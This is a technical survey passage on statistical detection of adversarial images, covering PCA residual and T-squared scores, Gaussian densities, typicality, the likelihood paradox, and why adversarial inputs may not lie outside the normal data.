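For large images, the covariance matrix becomes impractically large. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so the covariance matrix for images of that size has more than 22 billion entries. *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples* (Jere, Herbig and colleagues, 2020) avoids this matrix by treating the rows of a single image as the data. The resulting components describe how the rows of that image vary, so they cannot show how the image differs from normal images.

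### The residual and T-squared

The PCA residual is the squared distance between an input and its reconstruction:

$$Q(x) = \|x-\hat x\|^2 = \sum_{i=k+1}^{d} y_i^2.$$

Engineers call the squared residual the Q statistic or the squared prediction error (SPE). Its average over ordinary data is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues, which is 0.01 in the example. If the data are Gaussian, 1% of points lie more than 2.58 standard deviations (0.258 units) from the plane. A threshold of $0.258^2$, about 0.066, therefore gives a 1% false positive rate.

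An input 0.5 away from the mean along the third axis has a residual of 0.25, nearly four times the threshold, so the detector rejects it. If the same displacement is along the first axis, the residual is zero.

A companion score, T-squared, measures distance from the mean inside the retained subspace:

$$T^2(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

The shift of 0.5 along the first axis gives a T-squared of $0.25/9$, or 0.028, far below the 1% threshold of 9.21 for two components and Gaussian data. An input at the mean could move 9.1 units along the first axis or 6.1 along the second before T-squared reached that threshold, but only 0.26 along the third before the residual reached its own threshold.

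A detector can use both scores and reject an input when either is too high. If each threshold allows 1% false positives and the data are Gaussian, the two tests together reject about 2% of normal inputs. The defender then has to raise both thresholds to keep the overall rate at 1%.

### From factories to computer networks

Engineers developed the residual test to monitor industrial processes. Suppose the temperature and pressure in a boiler normally rise and fall together. If the temperature is a little high while the pressure is a little low, each reading is within its usual range, but the residual measures how far the pair departs from the usual relation. If both readings are very high together, the residual stays small but T-squared is large.

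Jackson and Mudholkar (1979) set out the test in *Control Procedures for Residuals Associated with Principal Component Analysis*, with one version for a single observation and another for a group. They assumed a known covariance matrix, which they thought reasonable for many uses in quality control. A factory that has run the same process for years comes closer to meeting that assumption than a defender who estimates thousands of variances from a few thousand images.

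When there are several discarded directions with different variances, the threshold has no simple exact formula. Jackson and Mudholkar's approximation uses the sums $\theta_m = \sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^m$ for $m = 1, 2, 3$:

$$Q_\alpha = \theta_1\left[1 + \frac{c_\alpha\sqrt{2\theta_2h_0^2}}{\theta_1} + \frac{\theta_2h_0(h_0-1)}{\theta_1^2}\right]^{1/h_0},\qquad h_0 = 1-\frac{2\theta_1\theta_3}{3\theta_2^2}.$$

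Here $\alpha$ is the false positive rate and $c_\alpha$ is the value that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$, which is 2.33 when $\alpha$ is 1%. In the three-axis example, $h_0$ is one third and the formula gives 0.0659, while the exact value is 0.0663. SAS's *The MVPMONITOR Procedure* still uses this formula for its control limits. A defender with many held-out normal images can instead set the threshold from those images' scores, as with a mixture.

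Process engineers commonly use the two scores together. Westerhuis (2000) describes a scheme that uses a statistic similar to T-squared to monitor the systematic part of the process and Q to monitor the rest. The SAS manual recommends re-examining the model and the physical process when variation appears outside the retained subspace.

*Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies* (Lakhina, Crovella and Diot, 2004) used the residual test to look for sudden changes in the traffic between two points in a computer network. Such a change affects every link on the route, but ordinary traffic can hide it on each one. Each input was therefore the traffic on every link in the network during one ten-minute interval. It had 49 numbers for Sprint's European network and 41 for Abilene, which mainly served American universities.

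Three or four components captured most of the variance, and the leading ones followed the daily rise and fall in traffic. To choose $k$, Lakhina and colleagues went through the components in order and stopped at the first one along which some interval lay more than three standard deviations from the mean. This rule kept four components in each of their three data sets. They then used Jackson and Mudholkar's formula to set a nominal false positive rate of 0.1%.

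To check the results, Lakhina and colleagues separately identified large anomalies in more detailed traffic records. Of the anomalies found by Fourier analysis, the residual test caught 9 of 9 in one week of Sprint traffic, with false alarms in 1 of 999 normal intervals. In another Sprint week, it caught 7 of 11, with no false alarms in 997 normal intervals. In a week of Abilene traffic, it caught 5 of 6, with false alarms in 10 of 1,002 normal intervals, about ten times the nominal rate. Lakhina and colleagues suggest that some of the Abilene alarms were real anomalies that the Fourier analysis missed because the data were noisier.

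*Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection* (Ringberg, Soule and colleagues, 2007) later found the method harder to tune. In a week of traffic from Abilene and from Geant, a European research network, small changes in $k$ could change the false positive rate by a factor of three or more.

The result in the three-axis example also depends on $k$. The detector catches the shift of 0.5 along the third axis only when $k=2$. With $k=1$, the residual also includes the second axis, which raises the 1% threshold from 0.066 to about 26.5, so the detector accepts the shift. With $k=3$, the residual is zero for every input, so the detector accepts everything.

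Ringberg and colleagues also found that a large anomaly in the data used for fitting can distort the retained subspace. For this reason, the test largely missed a brief but drastic event on Geant. In the three-axis example, suppose the fitting data contains 1,000 normal points and one point 100 units up the third axis. The variance along that axis rises from 0.01 to about 10, the highest of the three. PCA with $k=2$ now keeps the third axis and drops the second, so a shift of 0.5 along the third axis no longer changes the residual.

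### The link to a single Gaussian

The inverse of the covariance matrix has the same eigenvectors, with eigenvalues $1/\lambda_i$. The squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean is therefore a sum over the principal components, and it splits at $k$:

$$D(x)^2 = (x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu) = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i} = T^2(x) + R(x),\qquad R(x) = \sum_{i=k+1}^{d}\frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

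$R$ is the residual with each squared coordinate divided by its variance. A single Gaussian ranks inputs by $D^2$, so it uses the same information as a PCA detector with both T-squared and the residual. However, the PCA detector leaves the residual unscaled and sets separate thresholds for T-squared and the residual.

If all the discarded variances are equal, $Q$ and $R$ rank inputs identically, but otherwise they can disagree. With $k=1$ in the three-axis example, the shift of 0.5 along the third axis gives a $Q$ of 0.25, far below its threshold of 26.5, but an $R$ of 25, well above its threshold of 9.21. The scaling in $R$ keeps variation along the second axis from masking the shift along the third. It also makes $R$ depend on the smallest eigenvalues, which are the hardest to estimate, so $R$ has the same weakness as the ill-conditioned covariance matrices of a Gaussian mixture.

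In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020), Kamoi and Kobayashi used this split to study the tied-covariance detector of Kimin Lee and colleagues. Like Ahuja and colleagues, they found that a tied covariance fitted the classes of a small digit classifier badly, yet the detector had performed very well on larger networks.

One study used the 512 features from the last hidden layer of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 to test whether parts of the Mahalanobis distance could distinguish CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. The full distance had an AUROC of 93.9%, as did a single Gaussian fitted to all the data without regard to class. The first nine principal components, which hold about 70% of the variance, reached 88.1%, while the remaining 503 reached 94.1%. In this test, the detector worked as well using only the directions in which normal features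 vary least.

Those directions contribute little to classification. A linear classifier fitted to the first nine components classified 94.1% of the images correctly, the same as with all 512. With only the other 503, it classified 20.5% correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that adversarial inputs made with the fast gradient sign method, like the house numbers, varied more than normal inputs along the late components.

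### The variance of whitened coefficients

A variant of the residual uses whitening, which divides each coordinate by its standard deviation:

$$z_i = \frac{y_i}{\sqrt{\lambda_i}}.$$

Over normal data, every whitened coefficient has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) whiten an image's pixels and score the image by the variance among its later coefficients, from the 700th to the last of 784 for MNIST and from the 2,500th to the last of 3,072 for CIFAR-10. The score was often higher for adversarial images than for normal ones.

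If the score uses the last $n = d-k$ coefficients and $\bar z$ is their average, it is

$$v(x) = \frac1n\sum_{i=k+1}^{d}(z_i-\bar z)^2 = \frac{R(x)}{n} - \bar z^2.$$

The score $v$ is the scaled residual $R$ divided by the number of discarded directions, minus the square of the average coefficient. For most images the average is probably near zero and the subtraction hardly matters, but an attacker could exploit it. If every late coefficient equals 5, each is five standard deviations from its mean and $R$ is very large, but $v$ is zero because the coefficients are all equal. A detector that rejects only high variances accepts this input.

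Like $R$, the score is very sensitive to changes along directions with tiny eigenvalues, which helps against an attacker who ignores those directions.

### Changes inside the retained subspace

Any perturbation that lies entirely inside the retained subspace leaves the residual exactly as it was. To prove this, write $P = U_kU_k^\top$ for the projection and $r(x) = (I-P)(x-\mu)$ for the part of the input outside the subspace, so that $Q(x) = \|r(x)\|^2$. A perturbation inside the subspace is a combination of the first $k$ eigenvectors, $\delta = U_ka$ for some list of $k$ numbers $a$. Because the eigenvectors are perpendicular and have length 1, $U_k^\top U_k = I$, and so

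$$P\delta = U_kU_k^\top U_ka = U_ka = \delta,$$

$$r(x+\delta) = r(x) + \delta - P\delta = r(x).$$

The residual therefore stays the same regardless of the starting point or the size of the perturbation. In the three-axis example, even a shift of 5,000 along the first axis does not change it. $R$ and the variance of the whitened coefficients also stay the same, because both depend only on the discarded coordinates.

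Lakhina and colleagues recognised that the test could not detect an anomaly inside the subspace, but considered such an anomaly "very unlikely" because it would have to line up perfectly with the subspace. That is reasonable for accidents, but an attacker chooses the direction of his perturbation. If he knows $U_k$, he can project any perturbation onto the subspace with two matrix multiplications, though he then has to check that the result still changes the label.

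Nor does the alignment have to be perfect. Lakhina and colleagues give a size above which the test is certain to detect a perturbation from any normal starting point. For a direction $\theta$ of length 1 and a threshold $\tau$, it is

$$\frac{2\sqrt{\tau}}{\|(I-P)\theta\|}.$$

In the example, a perturbation along the third axis is guaranteed to be rejected only if it is longer than 0.52. This is twice 0.258, because an input can start 0.258 below the plane and end 0.258 above it without being rejected. If only a tenth of the perturbation's length points out of the plane, it must be longer than 5.2 to guarantee rejection.

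At least some classifiers can be fooled by perturbations that lie entirely inside the subspace. *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2017) trained classifiers on only the leading principal components as a defence. Attackers who knew about the defence could still fool these classifiers, although they needed perturbations up to five times as large. Such a classifier responds only to the part of a perturbation inside the subspace, so the attacker can remove the rest without
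changing the wrong label or increasing the perturbation's L2 norm. The residual is then the same as the original image's. The only complication is that the resulting image might contain pixel values outside the permitted range.

An ordinary classifier may also respond to the late components, and a residual test can catch attacks that rely on them. The increase that Bhagoji and colleagues measured suggests that avoiding those directions makes the attack somewhat harder. But in Kamoi and Kobayashi's ResNet, nine components were enough to recover the labels as accurately as all 512, so a classifier may have little need for the late ones. If an attacker could move the features along only those nine, he could change the label without changing a residual computed from the other 503. However, he controls the pixels, not the features, and their experiment did not test whether a small change to the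 pixels can do this.

### What T-squared adds

Adding T-squared lets the detector catch large shifts inside the subspace. In the three-axis example, it now rejects the shift of 5,000 along the first axis, and any other shift from the mean of more than 9.1. It still accepts the shift of 0.5, because normal inputs vary by much more than that along this axis.

T-squared does not stop an attacker from moving an input between classes that both lie well inside the cloud. Suppose the variance of 9 along the first axis comes from two equally common classes, centred at −2.9 and 2.9, each with a variance of 0.59. T-squared is 0.93 at either centre and zero at the midpoint, so the midpoint scores as the most normal point even though hardly any data lie there. An attacker can therefore move an input from one centre to the other without raising T-squared above its starting value.

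A detector with a separate PCA model for each class would reject the midpoint in this example. But the attacker can still move the input further, into the part of the acceptance region around the second class, just as with a separate density for each class.

### Normal data on a curved surface

PCA retains a flat subspace. If normal data lie on a curved surface, that subspace must be large enough to contain the whole surface, so it also contains regions with no data.

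Suppose normal points are spread evenly around a horizontal circle of radius 10, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the vertical direction. The variances are 50, 50 and 0.01, so PCA keeps the plane of the circle. The residual detects points above or below the plane, but it is zero at the centre of the circle, 10 units from any normal data. T-squared is 2 everywhere on the circle and 0 at the centre, so a limit slightly above 2 would reject points outside the circle and accept everything inside it. A single Gaussian also accepts the centre, because its score is the sum of T-squared and the scaled residual.

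Keeping only one component does not help either, because the residuals of normal points would then range from 0 to about 100, and the centre's residual would still be 0.

A Gaussian mixture can follow the circle, as it followed the rim of Ahuja and colleagues' ellipse. Another option is to replace PCA with a method that can follow a curve. Jere and colleagues suggest locally linear embedding, which describes each point in terms of its nearest neighbours. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried scoring an image by the difference between it and a neural network's reconstruction of it.

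Any such method gives a residual of zero wherever the reconstruction returns the input unchanged. A perfect model of the circle would give zero at every point on it. Suppose two classes occupy neighbouring arcs of the circle, and the classifier puts the boundary between them slightly in the wrong place. The classifier mislabels points between the true boundary and its own, and an attacker can reach them by moving an input along the circle. These points have zero residual and are as close to normal data as any other point on the circle.

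## Does a low likelihood mean an abnormal input?

A model can match the normal data exactly and still give its highest density to an input that never occurs. Premise 1, that the fitted score separates normal inputs from abnormal ones, can therefore fail even when the model is accurate. Several of the earlier failures came from models that described the data badly, such as a flat plane fitted to a circle.

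### Density, probability and typicality

Density is probability per unit of volume. To get the probability of a region $A$, we add up the density over all of it:

$$P(A) = \int_A p(x)\,dx.$$

A region's probability depends on its volume as well as its density, so a high-density region can have a tiny probability if its volume is small enough. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) point out in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that the density at a single input is not a probability. Typicality is different from both density and probability. An input is typical if its log-density is close to the average log-density of normal data, so an input can be atypical because its density is too high.

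In high dimensions, an input can be abnormal without having a low likelihood. For example, a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in every coordinate. A point's squared distance from the centre is a sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each, so the distance is usually close to $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55.4. 99% of points lie between 53.6 and 57.2 from the centre.

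The density is highest at the centre, where it is about $10^{667}$ times as high as at a distance of 55.4. Yet fewer than one point in a trillion falls within 50 of the centre, because the volume of a thin shell of radius $r$ is proportional to $r^{3071}$. Halving the radius from 55.4 raises the density by a factor of $10^{500}$ but shrinks the shell's volume by a factor of $10^{924}$, so the inner shell is $10^{424}$ times less probable. The centre is extremely untypical, with a log-density 1,536 above the average, or 39 standard deviations.

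Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, describe a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image. Samples from it never look like the grey image, although that image has the highest density. A detector that rejects only low densities therefore accepts the grey image as the most normal one possible. At a 1% false positive rate, it rejects only points more than 57.1 from the centre.

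### When a small change registers

The same Gaussian shows how little a small perturbation can affect the score. Adding $\delta$ to $x$ changes the squared distance from the centre to

$$\|x+\delta\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + 2x^\top\delta + \|\delta\|^2.$$

If $\delta$ has length 1 and a fixed direction, the last term is 1, and the middle term has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The perturbation therefore adds 1 to the squared distance on average. Among normal points, the squared distance has a standard deviation of about 78, so the detector that rejects 1% of normal points would reject about 1.03% of the perturbed ones, and its AUROC would be about 50.4%. For the detector to reject half of the perturbed points, the perturbation would need a length of about 13.6, a quarter of the distance to the centre.

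A shift has more effect when its direction depends on the point. Moving the point one unit directly away from the centre adds about 112 to the squared distance, and moving it one unit directly towards the centre subtracts about 110, which makes the point look more normal.

A perturbation is easier to detect along a direction in which normal data barely vary. A perturbation of length $\epsilon$ along a direction with standard deviation $\sigma$ shifts the squared Mahalanobis distance by $(\epsilon/\sigma)^2$, give or take $2\epsilon/\sigma$. With $\epsilon = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.05$, the shift is 400, give or take 40, and the detector rejects about 99% of the perturbed points.

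Real images have many directions in which they hardly vary, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, added random noise to photographs of house numbers and scored them with a neural density model trained on CIFAR-10. Without noise, the model assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 images. Once the noise had a standard deviation above roughly 0.01, about two and a half of the 256 brightness levels, the AUROC was close to 100%. Random noise spreads over all directions, including those in which normal images hardly vary, but an attacker can try to avoid those directions.

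### The same data in other coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, question whether density can define abnormality. Their argument applies even to low-dimensional data and perfectly fitted models.

Different lists of numbers can describe the same object. For example, we can describe a point in the plane by two coordinates or by a distance and an angle, and convert either description into the other without losing information. A perfect classifier would give the object the same label under both descriptions. Le Lan and Dinh propose that anomaly detection should meet the same standard, so that with unlimited data and a perfect model, whether an object counts as normal or abnormal would not depend on which reversible description we use.

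Density does not meet this standard. If $z = f(x)$ is the new description, its density is

$$p_Z(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|\det J_f(x)|},$$

where $J_f$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$, and the absolute value of its determinant tells how much $f$ stretches volume near $x$. The density falls where $f$ spreads points apart and rises where $f$ pushes them together. Since the amount of stretching can differ from place to place, the ranking of inputs by density can change.

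In one dimension, the cumulative distribution function $F(x)$, the probability of a value below $x$, removes the ranking entirely. Its derivative is the density itself, so with $z = F(x)$,

$$p_Z(z) = \frac{p_X(x)}{F'(x)} = \frac{p_X(x)}{p_X(x)} = 1.$$

For a standard Gaussian, the density is 0.399 at $x=0$ and 0.0044 at $x=3$, a ratio of 90. If we replace each $x$ with its cumulative probability, these points move to 0.5 and 0.9987, and both have a density of 1. Any stretch of length 0.95 between 0 and 1 now holds 95% of the data, so we can't use density to call one stretch normal rather than another. A typicality test does not help either, because every point has exactly the average log-density. Le Lan and Dinh note that a similar construction flattens densities in any number of dimensions, under mild conditions.

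Other functions can reverse the ranking. If $f$ stretches the axis a hundredfold around 0 and leaves the spacing near 3 unchanged, the density at the first point drops to 0.00399, below that of the second. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a change of coordinates can produce almost any desired score. For any continuous function $s(x)$ that stays above some positive number, there is a reversible change that alters only one coordinate and makes the density at each point equal $s(x)$.

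Requiring the features to follow a known distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, does not avoid this problem in two or more dimensions, as a second proof shows. The proof uses a transformation that flattens the density, rotates a small region so that a normal point and an abnormal one trade places, and then undoes the flattening. The data as a whole keep the same distribution, but the two points have exchanged densities.

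### What a good choice of coordinates concedes

Le Lan and Dinh argue that even the usual inputs result from choices unrelated to anomalies, such as how a camera's sensor is tuned or how a picture is shrunk. This is their reply to the objection that nobody chooses coordinates to sabotage a detector, since practitioners use pixels because cameras record them, or features because a network has learned to keep what matters for the label. They agree that deliberate tampering is rare.

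They also construct a case where a perfect model gives misleading results on ordinary pixel values. Among 15,625 randomly generated pixels, nearly all are shades of black and about one in 1,000 is white. A viewer would pick out the white ones. But the shades of black spread over a region of colour space 1,000 times as large as the white region, so black and white have the same density. A few pixels are a particular dark grey that is hard to tell from black and has a tenth of that density. Both a density threshold and a typicality test can single out the dark grey pixels while accepting the white ones.

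A reversible change of coordinates can change a region's density but not its probability, so white is rare in this example however we describe colour. But to use this fact, someone first has to decide that white is a region worth checking.

The objection therefore holds only if we also assume that the features are well chosen. Low density may be a good sign of abnormality in such features, but the defender has to justify the choice for the anomalies in question. With mixtures, only some choices matter. A linear change of coordinates stretches space equally everywhere, so it doesn't affect how inputs rank by density. The logarithm that Miller and colleagues applied to features before fitting a mixture does change the ranking. For a single positive feature, it multiplies the true density at $x$ by $x$, which raises the density of large values relative to small ones.

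Le Lan and Dinh consider density ratios more promising. The detector divides the density of normal data by a second, "background" density that describes the expected anomalies. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. An ordinary density threshold is equivalent to a ratio with a uniform background, so it also makes an assumption about anomalies, but an implicit one. With an explicit background, however, the defender has to specify in advance what anomalies look like, which anomaly detection was supposed to avoid.

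### Models that preferred a foreign dataset

Experiments had cast doubt on Premise 1 before this argument appeared. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues tested the premise with Glow, a normalising flow. A normalising flow is a neural network that reversibly maps each image to a point in a space where the data should follow a standard Gaussian, then uses the change-of-coordinates formula to compute the image's density.

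They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, whose images show animals and vehicles, and then used it to score SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They reported bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-density divided by 3,072, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389. Over a whole image, that gap makes the density about $2^{3300}$ times as high for the house numbers. A Glow model trained on small pictures of clothing also gave a higher likelihood to handwritten digits, at 1.833 bits per dimension against 2.958 for clothing.

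Two other kinds of neural density model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, gave the same result as Glow. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models changed almost nothing. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model.

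Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The two datasets have roughly the same average image, but SVHN images vary less around it. They used a rough approximation to predict SVHN's higher likelihood from these variances alone, for a version of Glow that stretches volume equally everywhere. When they greyed the images, which reduces the variance further, the likelihood rose as predicted.

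The simpler detectors have the same weakness. If we move each normal image 10% of the way towards the mean image, its squared Mahalanobis distance under a single Gaussian falls by 19%. In the 3,072-dimensional example, the average drops by more than seven standard deviations, from 3,072 to 2,488, so the faded images score as far more normal than the originals. The PCA residual and T-squared also fall by 19%.

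Kim and Yoon explain the reversal with a formula that they take from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. Let $P$ be the distribution of normal data, $Q$ that of foreign data, and $p$ the model. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p] = \mathrm{KL}(Q\|p) - \mathrm{KL}(P\|p) + H(Q) - H(P).$$

The left side is the average log-likelihood of normal inputs minus that of foreign inputs. KL measures how badly the model describes a distribution, and the entropy $H$ measures how spread out the distribution is. Even with a perfect model, for which $\mathrm{KL}(P\|p)$ is zero, normal inputs score lower on average when their entropy exceeds that of the foreign data by more than $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|p)$. For the faded images, the entropy terms contribute −324 and the KL term only +32, so normal images score 292 lower on average.

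### A preference for simple images

More recent work suggests that the reversal is one case of a wider pattern. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) used several kinds of network to rank the CIFAR-10 test images by estimated density. Images with smooth backgrounds and few details tended to rank highest, and busy images ranked lowest. They compared these rankings with the images' JPEG file sizes, which are smaller for simpler images. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the agreement was 0.90 for a version of PixelCNN, 0.76 for a diffusion model and 0.73 for iGPT, a model that predicts an image pixel by pixel.

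Training on complex images did not remove the preference. Lu and colleagues trained iGPT on only the image to which the original models had assigned the lowest likelihood, and its ranking of the test images still agreed with that of the fully trained model at 0.94 or better. For Glow, the agreement was 0.84 or better. One network, DINOv2, gave a ranking almost unrelated to those of the diffusion model, PixelCNN and iGPT. Lu and colleagues suspect that this is because DINOv2 was trained on much larger images.

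In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) searched for the images to which a diffusion model gives the highest density. They found blank or blurry images and cartoon-like drawings, although the training photographs contained no cartoons. In practice, ordinary sampling never returned such images, just as samples from the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian never land near its centre. On face photographs, the model's likelihood estimates had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the image.

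If the score largely measures simplicity, a normal picture may get a low likelihood just because it is cluttered, and such pictures will account for many of the detector's false positives.

### Typicality tests and other repairs

Nalisnick and colleagues proposed in 2019 to reject inputs whose likelihood is too high as well as those whose likelihood is too low. Their test takes a batch of $M$ inputs and computes

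$$\left|\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - \hat H\right|,$$

where $\hat H$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training images. It rejects the batch if the result exceeds a threshold set on batches of held-out normal images.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected every batch of ten house-number images and 1% of normal batches. With batches of two, it rejected only 42% of the house-number batches. For the model trained on clothing, it rejected all batches of ten digits but only 14% of batches of two. Averaging over a batch reduces the random variation between images, but a detector that judges single inputs has no batch to average over.

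In two cases even large batches did not help. A Glow model trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR-10 images nearly the same likelihoods as new faces, and a PixelCNN trained on clothing gave images of letters nearly the same likelihoods as new images of clothing. A likelihood threshold cannot separate two groups with the same likelihoods.

The Gaussian example shows that a test based on a single number can fail to detect an extreme coordinate. A point with one coordinate of 55.4 and zeros everywhere else is as far from the centre as we expect a normal point to be. It therefore passes both the density test and the typicality test, although one of its coordinates is 55 standard deviations from the mean.

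Kim and Yoon compared several fixes on the same flow model. The fixes include a correction for how well each image compresses, a likelihood ratio with a background model, a Gaussian mixture fitted to several statistics at once, and two typicality scores. One typicality score uses the distance from the $\sqrt d$ shell in the flow's Gaussian space, and the other uses the log-likelihood as above. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for four of their ten dataset pairs, with the normal dataset named first.

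| Score | CIFAR-10 / house numbers | CIFAR-10 / faces | Clothing / digits | Digits / clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 2.6 | 63.5 | 88.0 | 97.9 |
| Compression correction | 79.4 | 62.5 | 88.1 | 34.1 |
| Typicality (distance from shell) | 93.4 | 37.8 | 20.7 | 0.6 |
| Typicality (log-likelihood) | 88.7 | 36.3 | 77.0 | 96.9 |
| Likelihood ratio | 85.1 | 70.2 | 97.2 | 8.7 |
| Mixture of several statistics | 89.2 | 40.5 | 84.9 | 99.2 |
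| Kim and Yoon's method | 99.2 | 98.3 | 92.1 | 100.0 |
| Feature similarity alone | 99.5 | 98.9 | 94.5 | 100.0 |

Each older repair greatly improves the result for house numbers but falls below 50% on at least one other pair. To choose a suitable score, a defender would have to know which foreign data to expect.

Kim and Yoon's own method uses a classifier trained on ImageNet to compare an image's features with stored features of normal images. The method adds more noise to the image the less it resembles the stored ones, then computes the likelihood of the noisy result. A version that discarded the image and scored only the noise did about as well, and so did the similarity alone, without any density model. Kim and Yoon do not claim to beat the similarity alone. In an artificial test where the similarity had an AUROC of only about 76%, adding the likelihood raised it to 78–82%. But the normal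 data in that test were house numbers, for which the likelihood alone worked almost perfectly.

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticises the usual fixes for relying on one or a few numbers computed from the model's overall likelihood. Its method instead uses the likelihoods at every node of a layered density model, though it also evaluates inputs in batches.

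### Density in learned features

The strongest recent case for likelihood comes from modeling features instead of pixels. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) first trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 pixels, and it still assigned higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. When they trained one on features from a CIFAR-10 classifier, the likelihood separated the two datasets much better.

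They then used ImageNet as the normal data and four other datasets as the abnormal data. With features from one large vision transformer classifier, the likelihood had an average AUROC of 95.2% without using labels. A score similar to the PCA residual reached 92.9%, and the distance to nearby training images reached 92.5%. But with five other classifiers, the likelihood did worse than both.

When Ding and colleagues used networks trained without labels, the choice of features mattered more than the choice of score. The three methods had average AUROCs of 64% to 67% on features from a network called MAE, and 92% to 93% on features from DINOv2. On MAE features, the likelihood's AUROC for one collection of nature photographs was 41%, below the 50% expected by chance, so the reversal can occur in features too.

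It is also unclear whether a better density model makes a better detector. Ding and colleagues found that more accurate density estimates of DINOv2 features were associated with better detection. But *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that, with a score computed layer by layer, partly trained flow models mostly outperform fully trained ones.

A medical test shows how much detection depends on the features. Ding and colleagues treated images of healthy tissue as normal and tried to detect tumours. With features from a network trained on everyday photographs, all three methods had an AUROC of about 61%. With the better of two networks trained on tissue images, all three reached 88% or 89%. The tumours were the same in both cases, but only the second network's features placed most of them away from healthy tissue. A defender who fits a mixture or a PCA model to features needs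 those features to place adversarial inputs away from normal ones, and success with house numbers or tumours does not show that they will.

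## Do adversarial inputs lie outside the normal data?

An adversarial input starts out as a normal input, and the attacker usually changes it as little as possible. Under Premise 2, even this small change makes the input abnormal. People who argue about whether adversarial inputs lie inside or outside the legitimate distribution often mean different things by "inside" and "outside".

### Three meanings of "inside"

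An input may lie inside the normal data in three senses. It may be in the support of the true distribution, which is the set of inputs that can occur. It may be in a region of ordinary density, where normal inputs are about as common as elsewhere. Or it may be in the region that a particular detector accepts.

Suppose normal inputs are single numbers. Of these, 99.9% are spread evenly over two ranges, from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2, and the other 0.1% fall between 4 and 5. The defender fits one Gaussian, which peaks close to 0, and sets the threshold to reject the 1% of normal inputs farthest from the peak.

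| Input | In the support? | Ordinary density? | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1.999 | yes | yes | no |
| 4.5 | yes | no | no |
| 0 | no | no | yes |

The value 0 never occurs, but the detector treats it as almost perfectly normal. The value 4.5 does occur, though its density is only about 1/500 of the density at 1.5. The value 1.999 is as common as 1.5, but the detector rejects it, which is a false positive.

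For photographs, lying inside the support is a weak condition. Camera sensors add random noise to every pixel, so a camera could produce almost any image close to a photograph, if only with a tiny probability. Having ordinary density is a stronger condition, but nobody knows the true density of photographs. Only membership in the detector's acceptance region can be checked directly, and it alone determines whether an attack gets past the detector. The true distribution still matters, because a detector that models it well will tend to accept inputs with ordinary density under it.

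### An argument that they must lie outside

Random sampling rarely hits the "pockets" of adversarial inputs that Szegedy and colleagues described, but that may only be because the pockets are small, and their small size would not help a detector.

*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* tries to show that adversarial inputs must follow a different distribution from normal data. A classifier sees a limited number of examples, so it learns only an approximation of each class's true distribution. The paper argues that adversarial inputs can't follow this learned distribution, because the classifier would then label them correctly instead of mislabeling them.

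Classifiers also mislabel normal inputs. The CIFAR-10 network that Carlini and Wagner used got 8.5% of them wrong. As a group, those images probably differ from the rest, perhaps because they are darker or more cluttered, but each is a normal image. A wrong label therefore doesn't prove that an input lies outside the normal data.

The paper also grants that adversarial inputs are consistent with the true distribution of their class, because an altered 7 is still a 7. That goes too far in the other direction, because an image can belong to a class and still be very unlikely under that class's distribution. For example, a 7 covered in faint speckles is still a 7, even if nobody ever writes 7s that way.

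### Comparing sets of inputs

The paper's experiments used a two-sample test, which takes two sets of inputs and asks whether they came from the same distribution. The test measures the gap between the sets by their maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a kernel $k$, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel gives 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. If $x$ and $x'$ are independent normal inputs and $y$ and $y'$ are independent suspect ones, then

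$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

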